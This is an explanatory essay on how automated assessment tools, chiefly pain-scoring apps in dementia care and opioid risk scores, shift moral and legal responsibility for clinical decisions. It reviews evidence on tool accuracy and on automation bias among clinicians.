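# How delegating assessments to automated tools shifts responsibility for decisions

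## What is delegated, and what does responsibility mean?

An assessment tool is software that turns data about a person into a reading, score, label or recommendation. Hospitals use such tools to estimate pain or the risk of infection, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, insurers to sort claims, and employers to rank applicants. A decision-maker, meaning a person or body with formal authority, still acts on the result, as when a doctor prescribes treatment or a judge passes sentence. Delegation means letting the tool do all or part of an assessment that the decision-maker would otherwise make. When a wrong assessment harms someone, people disagree about who is responsible, partly because they mean different things by "responsible".

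How common such tools are depends on what one counts. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 American doctors in January and February 2026. Its summary reports that over 80% use AI at work, double the share in 2023. The exact figure, 81%, includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Only 72% named at least one use of their own, and that is the figure to compare with 38% in 2023, though changes to the questionnaire make even this comparison rough.

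Much of this use is reading and paperwork. In the same survey, 39% of American doctors had AI summarise research and standards of care, and 28% had it summarise patients' charts. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. But paperwork and assessment overlap, since a chart summary that leaves out a fall can mislead a doctor as badly as a wrong diagnosis. Care homes also use automated assessments. PainChek (2026), an Australian company whose phone app scores pain in people who may be unable to describe it, reports more than 2,000 aged care facilities under contract and over 20 million assessments to date.

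### The nurse, the app and the broken hip

In an invented case, a nurse is working the evening shift in the dementia ward of a nursing home. One resident, who can no longer speak, has fallen while no one was watching and broken his hip. He is restless when she reaches him. She takes a short video of his face with a phone app and fills in a checklist, and the app returns a low pain score. She charts the score and moves on. Nobody gives him pain relief or calls the doctor, and the fracture goes untreated for three days.

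The app in the story resembles PainChek, whose maker says it scans the face for nine expressions in three seconds and combines the results with observations the carer enters in digital checklists. So the nurse delegates only part of the assessment. Brett and Severn note in a Canadian health-technology review that the app automates the facial part in the hope of reducing bias in how carers judge expressions.

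Regulators also foresaw the danger in the story. In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) allowed PainChek Adult onto the American market for non-verbal nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia. The risks it listed included a falsely low output that leads staff to leave pain untreated. It traced that risk both to software failures and to users misreading the result.

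Refusing the app does not ensure that a care home assesses pain well, and the nurse might also have missed the hip pain without it. *Implementing PainChek and PARO to Support Pain Assessment and Management* (Pu, Coppieters and colleagues) notes that pain in people with dementia is common but often undiagnosed and untreated. NHS England reports that care homes under-use the paper alternatives because these take a lot of work and rely on the assessor's judgement.

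The resident's family could put their questions to at least five parties, and each had a different grip on events.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Taking the reading, looking further, calling the doctor | That the resident was restless; perhaps what the app can miss |
| Doctor | Examining the resident, prescribing | Whatever the ward passed on |
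| Care home | Buying the app, staffing, training, the ward's procedures | How staff really used the app |
| Maker | Design, testing, instructions and warnings | How often the app erred in tests, and on whom |
| Regulator | Whether the maker could sell the app, and on what terms | The evidence the maker submitted |

As a condition of sale, the FDA requires the maker to test the app clinically on the intended patients and prove that the intended users can interpret the output correctly from the instructions alone. The maker must also disclose any groups for whom the app may not perform as expected.

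### The assessment and the decision

An assessment, such as "this patient is in severe pain", is a claim about the patient that can be true or false. The decision to give him morphine depends on that assessment, but also on the side effects of opioids, his wishes and the chance that something other than pain is causing his distress. People who defend a tool by saying that it only informs a professional's decision are relying on the distinction between assessment and decision.

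An assessment can settle the decision it is meant to inform. Nobody should give morphine to a patient who is not in pain, so once the chart shows a low pain score, the nurse still has the authority to seek pain relief but no reason to use it. A high score would have left her with choices, because severe pain might call for a strong drug, a mild one, an X-ray or a phone call. After a low score, her authority matters only if she can dispute the score, which takes time, training, some evidence of her own and managers who will not hold it against her.

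The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes judges in several American states who were in a similar position. They consulted software that scored a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, a civil society organisation's investigation, which analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants, showed that judges did not fully understand how the program arrived at its probabilities, partly because the method was proprietary. The judges kept the power to sentence and could ignore a score, but they could hardly correct it without knowing what went into it.

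Assessments also contain decisions. Someone has to choose the score at which "mild" becomes "severe", and a cut-off that spares residents needless opioids will also leave more pain untreated. If the tool's maker picks the cut-off, it has made part of the treatment decision for every resident in advance.

### Four degrees of delegation

How much authority the nurse keeps depends on how the home uses the tool. She keeps the most when the tool is one input among several. The FDA intended this kind of use for the PMD-200, a monitor for patients under general anaesthesia, which clinicians should treat as "an adjunct to clinical judgment" and read alongside other vital signs. It attached a similar condition to the pain app. A nurse working this way would weigh the low score against the resident's restlessness, and might well decide that the restlessness mattered more.

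Delegation goes further when the tool's output becomes the default, which stands unless a person overrides it by deciding differently. Suppose the home's procedure is to give nothing after a low score unless the nurse writes down a reason. She is still free to act, but overriding the score takes ten minutes and leads to an awkward conversation if she is wrong, while following it has no such drawbacks for her.

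Automation bias can lead a ward to go from using a tool's output as one input to following it by default, without anyone choosing the change. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output without enough checking, including when the output is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies the term to trusting a tool too little, but the usual meaning is narrower. In an order published next to its *Classification of the Adjunctive Pain Measurement Device for Anesthesiology* (2026), the FDA required the label of a device that works with ultrasound machines to warn against over-reliance on the device's output.

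A tool can also determine which cases a human sees at all. PainChek advises carers to consult the resident's doctor if the pain score is unchanged or worse after an intervention such as medication or massage. This is sensible advice for high scores, but if staff come to treat the score as the only reason to call, the doctor never hears about the residents the app has missed. In the hip case, the doctor makes no decision and cannot override the reading because it never reaches them.

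At the far end, the tool is the sole assessor, and its output triggers the action without any human assessment. This would happen if the app's score fed straight into a medication schedule. The FDA ruled that out by classing the app as an aid and not a stand-alone diagnostic tool. But if carers tick through the checklist by habit and look at the resident only through the phone, the home is in practice using the app as the sole assessor, even though it is classed as an aid.

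### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show how many meanings the word "responsible" has. Karin Boxer discusses the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning that this was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it, although he said the winter storms were responsible. The courts held him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to cases that involve software.

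Causal responsibility means being a cause of an outcome. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The low reading is a cause under this test because it belongs to such a set, along with the nurse's trust in it, the resident's inability to speak and the lack of any other check. The nurse's moving on is also a cause. The test identifies many causes without ranking them, and it applies to storms and software as well as to people.

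Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues argue that an app can have a task, but it cannot have moral duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, or legal duties, because no legal system counts it as a person. They also argue that a role is fair to assign if it is clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a home tells one nurse to double-check every reading and also to finish a round of forty residents by nine, the role probably fails the last two criteria.

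Moral responsibility means being a fit target of praise or blame, and philosophers usually require both control and knowledge for it. Antony Duff illustrates these conditions in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) with a guest who knocks over a valuable vase. The guest is not to blame if a running child shoved him into it, since he had no control, or if someone had just put it behind a door he was opening, since he could not have known it was there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a school, the attributionists, who would drop the control condition. They think it is enough that the conduct reflects the person's own judgements about what matters.

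For the nurse, knowledge is the harder condition. She knew she was charting a low score, but not that she was leaving a fracture untreated. Ignorance normally excuses, but most philosophers hold that it does not if the person is to blame for being ignorant, and she might be if she had skipped the training on what the app can miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a dispute over when ignorance is blameworthy. On the strict view, people are to blame only for wrongs they were conscious of at the time, or for ignorance that resulted from an earlier, conscious wrong. Far fewer people would then be blameworthy than most suppose, and a nurse who sincerely trusted the app would be blameless unless she had, for example, skipped the training knowing that this was wrong. Critics give the example of a babysitter who forgets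 a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. She seems blameworthy even though she never thought of the allergy. On the critics' view, the nurse may be to blame if she had learned that a restless resident with a low score needs a second look and failed to think of it.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects. It comes before blame and can exist without it. In Duff's example, a driver who has hit a parked car owes the owner an explanation, even if he is cleared because he swerved to miss a child. Until he gives one, the owner may presume he was at fault. Duff separates such an answer, which admits that the driver did the damage, from a denial that he did it. When the family asks why nobody examined the hip, the nurse's reply that "the app showed no pain" could mean that she decided and had good reason to rely on the reading, or that the app decided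 and she didn't. She is entitled to try the first answer, but the second is false if the decision was hers to make.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. (Duff uses the word more broadly, to include moral blame.) In common-law countries such as England and the United States, liability is usually based on negligence. Porter and colleagues list what a claimant must show: the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm was of a kind the duty covers. A party can also be liable without being at fault, as when an employer is liable for an employee's negligence or a manufacturer for a defective product.

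Small changes to the story can change one kind of responsibility without changing the others. If the resident had been calm, and the low score came from a software fault that nobody on the ward could have detected, the nurse would still be one cause of the delay and would still owe the family an explanation, but she would not be to blame. If he had been crying out and she relied on the score anyway, she would be to blame, but the home, as her employer, might be the one that has to pay. If the home responded to the accident only by adding "verify every reading" to her job description, it would increase her role responsibility without giving her any more control.

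### Sharing, shedding and imposing

Several parties share responsibility when each meets the conditions for being responsible for part of what happened. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. That difficulty does not excuse those involved, since many of them could have acted differently.

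A party sheds responsibility when it meets the conditions for responsibility but escapes the consequences. A care home does this if its managers tell the family that the algorithm made the decision. Porter and colleagues reject any such transfer, because software is neither a moral agent nor a legal person and so cannot take over a duty. Some philosophers argue that for some harms nobody meets the conditions, which they call a responsibility gap. But managers who chose the app and wrote the procedure cannot assume that their case is such a gap.

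Responsibility is imposed when blame or cost falls on someone who does not meet the conditions for being responsible. Porter and colleagues think the person most exposed is the human nearest the harm, who is last in a long chain, most visible and often easiest to sue. On the ward, that person is the nurse. Requiring her to answer for every reading could be a fair way of sharing responsibility if the home also gave her time to examine residents and permission to override the score. Without both, the home imposes responsibility on her for a judgement she was not allowed to make.

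## What can a machine reading of pain or symptoms tell the decision-maker?

What a pain score measures and how often it is wrong determine whether a care home can fairly expect a nurse to check a low score. Nobody can observe another person's pain directly, so a pain tool works from outward signs, such as a frown or a racing heart. Its developers have to decide which signs count as pain and whose opinion of those signs to rely on.

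### From a face to a score

Tools that read faces grew out of a method for human observers. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021) describes the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. An observer records which of 44 small movements make up an expression and grades most of them by strength. A later review of 37 studies found that a handful of these movements reliably separate people in pain from people who are not. Those in pain lower their brows, tighten the muscles around their eyes, wrinkle their nose or raise their upper lip, and open their mouth. People with cognitive impairment make the same movements when in pain. But an observer needs about 100 hours to learn the system and about 100 minutes to code one minute of video, which is too slow for a busy ward.

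Automated tools take over the coding. A camera records the face, and software finds it in each frame, marks points around the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, and corrects for the tilt of the head. The software then extracts features, which are numbers that describe the face, such as how far the brows have dropped or the wrinkles beside the nose have deepened. A model converts these features into a score. To build the model, developers feed it many recordings, each with a label such as "pain" or "no pain", and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on recordings they held back. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* (Viderman, Kalikanov and colleagues, 2026) explains that in newer systems the model derives its own features from the raw images.

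Other tools follow the same steps with signals from the body, such as heart rate, sweat on the skin, muscle activity or brain waves, but fear affects these signals in much the same way as pain. Walter, Gruss and colleagues (2020), in *What About Automated Pain Recognition for Routine Clinical Use?*, think that physiological signals alone are of very little use for distinguishing pain from delirium, panic or difficulty breathing, any of which an intensive-care patient may have.

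*A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* (Atee, Hoti and Hughes, 2018) presents PainChek as a more systematic way to assess people with advanced dementia than existing methods. The face is only one of six domains in its score. A carer fills in checklists for the other five: voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the body. Much of the score is therefore the sum of the carer's own observations. If the carer rushes the checklists and misses a sign, the total will be lower but will look just as exact.

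### What the label decides

The label that developers train a model to predict determines what its score means. By 2019, about 41% of the published work on reading pain from faces used one collection of videos, the UNBC-McMaster archive, which shows 25 people with shoulder pain moving their arms. Each video comes with the patient's own pain rating, an observer's rating and a score that experts computed from the facial movements. A model learns to predict whichever of these it is trained on, so its output may estimate what the patient would say or what an onlooker would think. Another popular collection, BioVid, contains recordings of 87 people whom researchers exposed to four levels of heat. Its label is the heat level, so a model trained on it estimates the setting of a heating device.

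| Label used in training | What the score estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own rating | What the patient would say | Some patients cannot give one, and people use rating scales differently |
| An observer's rating | What an onlooker would conclude | Observers tend to underestimate pain |
| Coded facial movements | How strongly the face shows pain | Some people in pain show little |
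| A known stimulus | How strong the stimulus was | The same stimulus hurts people differently |

Pain is an experience, so developers can't check a tool that reads it against a better instrument, as they could with a thermometer. A person can feel pain when the nervous system registers no damage, and the reverse also happens. Clinicians therefore usually treat the patient's own report as the standard, although it has faults too. In one of Prkachin and Hammal's studies, people held a hand or arm in painfully cold water and often rated it "worst pain imaginable" on one scale, then chose a much milder description on another. Researchers can still test whether a tool's scores change as expected, for example by falling after a painkiller and rising when a patient moves an injured limb. Such results support the tool in general but don't show that any particular reading is right.

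Viderman and colleagues point out that the labels are weakest for the patients who most need the tools. Infants and people with advanced dementia cannot rate their own pain, so developers base the labels on observers' ratings or a known stimulus instead. If experienced nurses regularly miss a certain kind of pain in dementia, a model trained on their ratings will miss it too, and a test against similar nurses' ratings will count each miss as a correct answer.

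A model can read scans accurately without measuring pain. Viderman and colleagues found some of the most consistent results, with accuracy between 93% and 98%, in models that identify worn discs and damaged joints on medical images. But many people with worn discs feel no pain. Such a model can help a doctor look for the source of a patient's backache, but it cannot show whether the patient's back hurts.

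### How accurate are the tools?

Viderman and colleagues reviewed 47 studies published up to July 2025. Models that detect pain often reached an accuracy above 85% or 90%, but models that classify it from faces, brain waves or muscle signals ranged from 58% to 99%. The models had very different tasks. The one that reached 99% used facial muscle sensors to distinguish no pain from the most that volunteers could tolerate. The one that reached 58% used facial movements to sort older Asian patients with chronic pain by severity. It did worst on moderate pain, and the researchers advised against using it to adjust opioid doses.

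The most impressive comparison with human staff in the review is a French study by Fontaine and colleagues, who trained a model on photographs of 1,189 surgical patients. The model detected 89.7% of patients whose pain was at least 4 out of 10, while nurses detected 44.9%, which is a serious argument for such tools. But it detected only 77.5% of those with pain of 7 or more, and its estimates were off by 2.4 points on average, which can be the difference between mild and moderate pain.

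A system's detection rate also means little without its false alarm rate. One of the first systems trained on the shoulder-pain videos flagged 82% of the frames that showed pain, but also 30% of those that did not.

Accuracy tends to drop when a tool is used on new people. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* (El Othmani and Naouali, 2026) reports that the best models miss the labelled score in the shoulder-pain videos by about 0.7 points on average, but by more than 2 points when researchers apply a model to another dataset. Small samples are one likely reason. Work on a related task suggests that models keep improving until they have trained on about 60 people, and the shoulder-pain archive has 25.

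Accuracy also varies with the face being read. Prkachin and Hammal describe a test where standard software placed its facial points less accurately on older people with dementia than on older people living independently. Retraining the software on similar faces helped considerably, so developers can fix some of this if they collect the right data. The evidence on skin colour is mixed. In a study that Viderman and colleagues review, a model trained mostly on European faces detected some pain-related movements better on European faces, but readily detected others on African faces.

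Specialists favour automatic pain assessment but disagree about what it is good for. *Expert consensus on feasibility and application of automatic pain assessment* (Cascella, Ponsiglione and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 pain experts to rate ten statements and required 75% agreement. Eight statements passed, including one that the tools help monitor pain in real time. The two that failed were that the tools work for both acute and chronic pain, and that they could improve treatment. Each got 19 votes, one short of the threshold. The doubt about treatment matters because improving it is the main reason to measure pain. There is little trial evidence that the tools do so. In one randomised trial that Viderman and colleagues include, physiotherapists who had a decision-support tool got no better results than colleagues without it.

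### PainChek in care homes

The PainChek app has been tested more on its intended patients than most pain tools. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) assessed 103 American nursing home residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment, at rest and after movement. One rater used the app and another used the Abbey Pain Scale, a paper form, and neither knew the other's result. The raters agreed in 92.7% of cases of no pain, 69.1% of mild, 75% of moderate and 83.3% of severe pain. Two of the five authors list PainChek as their affiliation.

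These figures measure agreement between the app and the Abbey scale, which also relies on a member of staff watching the resident. The study is therefore good evidence that the app can replace the form, but weaker evidence that either of them detects pain correctly. If a resident is in pain but shows no sign of it in their face or behaviour, both will record no pain, and the match will be counted as a success.

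An earlier British study, *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021), collected 302 pairs of assessments from only 22 residents. All of them had a painful condition, so the study provides little evidence of how often the app would raise a false alarm for a resident without one. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* reports good reliability and validity for people with dementia, but leaves open how the app would fit into the wards' routines and computer systems.

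*Faces of Pain in Dementia* analysed a large number of the app's assessments from ordinary practice and concluded that facial expressions are strong indicators of pain in people with dementia. Prkachin and Hammal warn against assuming that a person who shows no pain feels none, because in many studies a substantial share of people in pain showed no sign of it in their behaviour. A calm face is therefore only weak evidence of comfort.

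### What a nurse may infer from a reading

Even a good tool can be wrong half the time when it reports pain. In an invented example, a group of care homes takes one reading from each of 1,000 residents, 100 of whom are in serious pain. The tool gives a high reading to 90 of those 100 (a sensitivity of 90%) and a low reading to 810 of the other 900 (a specificity of 90%). The other 90 residents who are not in serious pain also get high readings, so 90 of the 180 high readings are wrong.

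| | In serious pain | Not in serious pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reading | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Low reading | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 high readings, 90 are wrong, a false discovery rate of 50%. Of the 820 low readings, 10 are wrong, a false omission rate of 1.2%. There are so many false alarms because residents without serious pain outnumber the others nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces as many high readings as the residents in serious pain do. The overall accuracy is 90%, but a tool that gave everybody a low reading would be just as accurate here without identifying any of the residents in serious pain.

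A high reading raises the chance that a resident is in serious pain from 10% to 50%. That is a good reason for the nurse to examine him, but not enough on its own to give him morphine. A low reading reduces the chance from 10% to 1.2%. If the resident is also calm and moving normally, the nurse can reasonably go on to the next room.

The man with the broken hip was restless and had just fallen, so he was more likely to be in serious pain than the average resident. If half of all residents in that condition are in serious pain, then among 1,000 of them the same tool would miss 50 of the 500 in pain and correctly clear 450 of the others. One low score in ten would be wrong, about eight times the rate in the homes at large. A second scan may not help much, because if his face shows little pain now, it will probably show little in five minutes. The nurse would learn more from evidence the app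 did not use, such as an examination of the hip.

Clinicians may be willing to accept tools that are not accurate enough. Walter and colleagues surveyed 102 anaesthesia and intensive-care staff at a German hospital, and most said they would accept a tool that recognises pain correctly more than 80% of the time. In the example of 1,000 residents, 100 of them in pain, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would miss 20 residents in pain and raise 180 false alarms alongside 80 true ones. About seven in ten alarms would be false, and staff might start to ignore them.

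### Symptom checkers

The same arithmetic applies to symptom checkers and chatbots that assess how urgently people need care. Their most dangerous error is under-triage, or directing someone to less urgent care than they need. A published under-triage rate is hard to interpret unless readers know which group it is a percentage of. Suppose the 1,000 residents were users of a symptom checker, and the 100 in serious pain were emergencies. The 10 misses would be 10% of the emergencies, 1% of all users and 1.2% of the users whom the checker did not direct to emergency care. A company could truthfully advertise any of these figures, but the 10% is the one that matters to someone having a heart attack, because it measures how often the checker misses an emergency.

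With a symptom checker, the patient is the decision-maker, with no nurse present and perhaps no other assessment to compare with the tool's. In 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reported that people seldom met a conflict between an AI's assessment and their doctor's, and rarely sided with the AI when they did. Most asked for clarification, reinterpreted the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation, or went to another doctor. This is reassuring only about people who have seen a doctor, because someone who stays at home because of a chatbot's answer does not find out whether a doctor would have disagreed.

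### When the score competes with the patient's word

A pain app can help when people with advanced dementia cannot describe their pain. NarxCare, a program that scores American patients on their risk of misusing opioids, is used on people who can speak for themselves. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) describes it as the dominant platform of its kind. Doctors consult the score when deciding whether to prescribe an opioid, and pharmacists when deciding whether to dispense it.

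Bamboo Health, the company behind NarxCare, keeps its method secret. According to Pozzi, who relies on research by Oliva, the NarxCare score takes into account how far a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, how many prescribers she has, how she pays, and whether she has a criminal record or a history of sexual abuse. Several of these have innocent explanations, since people in rural areas travel further and people with complicated illnesses see more specialists. The score can therefore go up because a patient is very ill, which is also a reason she might need strong pain relief.

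Pozzi retells the case of Kathryn, whose endometriosis caused severe abdominal pain. A hospital gave her opioids, then discharged her a few days later, still unwell and without an explanation. Her gynaecologist also stopped treating her. She turned out to have a very high risk score. Bamboo Health says that its scores "are intended to aid, not replace, medical decision making", and her doctors were formally free to ignore them. In practice the score had become a default that was dangerous to override, because a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks being known as an overprescriber and, in the extreme, losing her licence.

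Pozzi argues that such scores can cause epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. Fricker distinguished two kinds. In testimonial injustice, a listener finds a speaker less credible because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of an experience, or make others understand it, because the shared concepts are missing or do not fit. Before medicine recognised postnatal depression, for example, women who had it often thought they were failing as mothers.

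Pozzi's argument about hermeneutical injustice has three steps. First, the program has unearned authority, because it determines what "high risk" means and nobody at the bedside can inspect or correct it. Second, this prevents doctor and patient from understanding each other. Kathryn could not explain away a score she did not know about, and her doctors could not tell her how the program had produced it. Third, the harm is greatest for people who already struggle to be heard, such as minorities and patients with stigmatised conditions. In a companion paper, *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi adds that clinicians come to treat the score as a measure of the patient's trustworthiness.

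It is also a mistake to stop believing that a patient is in pain because of her risk score. The score predicts what she may do with a drug and contains no information about whether she is in pain now. Kathryn could have been at high risk of addiction and in agony at the same time. Few people can foresee their own addiction, so her word is weak evidence about that risk, but it is the best available evidence about her pain.

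Pain readings can compete more directly with the patient's word. In *AI and the Complexity of Pain*, Naeem (2025) argues that automated pain detection relies on a narrow set of signs and on data that isn't diverse enough, so it may fail people whose pain looks different, many of whom already struggle to get clinicians to believe them. Naeem wants developers to gather more varied data, make their algorithms explainable and keep revising them.

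A second piece of software can make the problem worse. *The doctor will polygraph you now* found that language models making simulated decisions often relied on data-driven predictions instead of what the patient had reported, even when another illness could have distorted the voice recordings used for those predictions.

A reading that contradicts patients' accounts can also make them trust themselves less. People with chronic pain have often been doubted when they describe it. If a device then indicates little or no pain, some may start to wonder whether they are exaggerating, and say less at the next appointment. A reading that agrees with them could give them the confidence to speak up, but a clinician who believes them only after a machine confirms their account is trusting the machine rather than them.

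### The case for the tools

Human assessment of pain is also biased. *The downgrading of pain sufferers' credibility* surveys decades of research in which patients, especially those with chronic pain, report that clinicians do not believe them. Observers tend to underestimate pain even when they can see the signs, and the French nurses missed more than half of the patients whose pain was at least 4 out of 10. When a resident cannot speak, a tool has no testimony to override, and it may be the only way his pain gets recorded.

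This reply is strong for patients who cannot report their pain, provided the tool has worked on people like them. It is weaker for someone like Kathryn, who could report hers. Automation also does not remove human bias if biased observers supplied the labels.

Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, objects that critics tend to presume epistemic injustice where they ought to demonstrate it. On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice requires prejudice. A nurse who ignores a resident's groans because she trusts the app too much shows automation bias and may harm him, but she need not be prejudiced against him. Listeners may also have good reason to give a statement less weight if better evidence contradicts it. Even a real injustice has to be weighed against other medical concerns, such as whether the tool makes care more accurate. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice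 as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that epistemic justice helps to make human control over medical AI meaningful.

Hummel is right that one patient's story cannot show how common the problem is. His point about prejudice weakens the testimonial version of Pozzi's argument more than the hermeneutical one, because Fricker treats hermeneutical injustice as a fault in the structure of a practice, for which no one is to blame. The point about better evidence is also weaker for pain than for most of medicine, because no instrument can show that a patient is wrong about being in pain in the way a scan can show that she is wrong about having a tumour.

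### Who should own the reading?

Responsibility for assessing pain can be unclear before a clinic adopts any software. Kamsteeg (2025), in *Towards an AI-Empowered Multimodal Pain Assessment Tool for Cancer-Related Pain*, interviewed oncologists and found that ambiguity about who was responsible was one of five main obstacles to assessing cancer pain. The oncologists were interested in an automated tool if it was clinically validated, they could interpret its output and it fitted into their work. In a clinic where responsibility is unclear, a tool would produce readings that nobody in particular had to act on.

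The clinicians in these studies mostly want to keep the judgement for themselves. For *Health Care Professionals' and Parents' Perspectives on the Use of AI*, Racine, Chow and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals and 20 parents at neonatal intensive care units in Toronto and London, where preterm babies may go through 10 or more painful procedures a day. The professionals all said that a pain monitor could inform their judgement but not replace it. They also asked what should happen when they disagreed with the monitor, and whether it was right to monitor pain without doing anything to manage it. One feared that colleagues would dismiss a baby's pain because the machine had found none, even when the pain was obvious to anyone who looked at the baby.

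The parents generally supported the monitor, though some expected it to add to their distress. They wanted human care to remain central and a choice about whether staff used the monitor on their child. They can only choose if someone tells them about the tool. Nobody had told Kathryn that an automated system was involved in her care. In Cascella and colleagues' panel, 25 of the 26 experts agreed that patients must know when clinicians use AI to assess their pain and what the AI's limits are.

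## Does a tool's assessment change how people judge and how responsible they feel?

The neonatal staff in Toronto and London wanted a pain monitor to inform their judgement without replacing it. Researchers can test whether people manage this by giving them deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

### Following wrong advice

The problem predates chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the product's rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

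Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial for which researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

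If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Some of that loss may come from missing the benefit of good advice rather than from being misled, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the first of these problems by asking for an unaided answer before showing advice. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw an answer from a language-model system that cites its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones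 to wrong ones.

In 48 cases, the doctor was right and the system was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them, so they were not following the system blindly. They dropped their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought no source did. The doctors judged the citations themselves, and those already inclined to accept the system's answer may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. The study therefore doesn't show that the apparent support caused the doctors to drop their answers.

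Wrong AI assessments mislead beginners most. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments when an AI's estimate of cancer risk was correct, and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Residents early in their training did much worse with the wrong estimates, while advanced residents' performance changed little. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average, and students' accuracy by 9.6.

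*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that an AI aid for diagnosing autism could particularly help inexperienced clinicians. But participants were right 62.5% of the time when the aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. If a care home buys a pain app so that less experienced staff can assess residents, the people using the app will be those least able to spot its mistakes.

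### How often does this happen in practice?

Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond to a mistake, but not how often they encounter one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI tool for lung pathology in which the tool's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted the wrong prediction and lost accuracy as a result in 12 of those 120, which is 10% of the tool's errors and 0.2% of all observations.

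Other pathologists did worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper reports this as a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate was higher when the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make such errors more common, though it seemed to make them larger.

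The nurse in the hip case may face a higher risk than the lung pathologists did, because a low score is wrong more often for a restless resident who has just fallen than for most other residents. She would have learned to trust the app from using it with those other residents, much as the radiologists learned to trust their product from ten correct ratings, and nothing on the screen would have shown her that a low score was less reliable for this one.

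Her app also gave a reassuring result, which can make people less attentive. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a low pain score resembles a missing flag because neither gives the reader anything to inspect.

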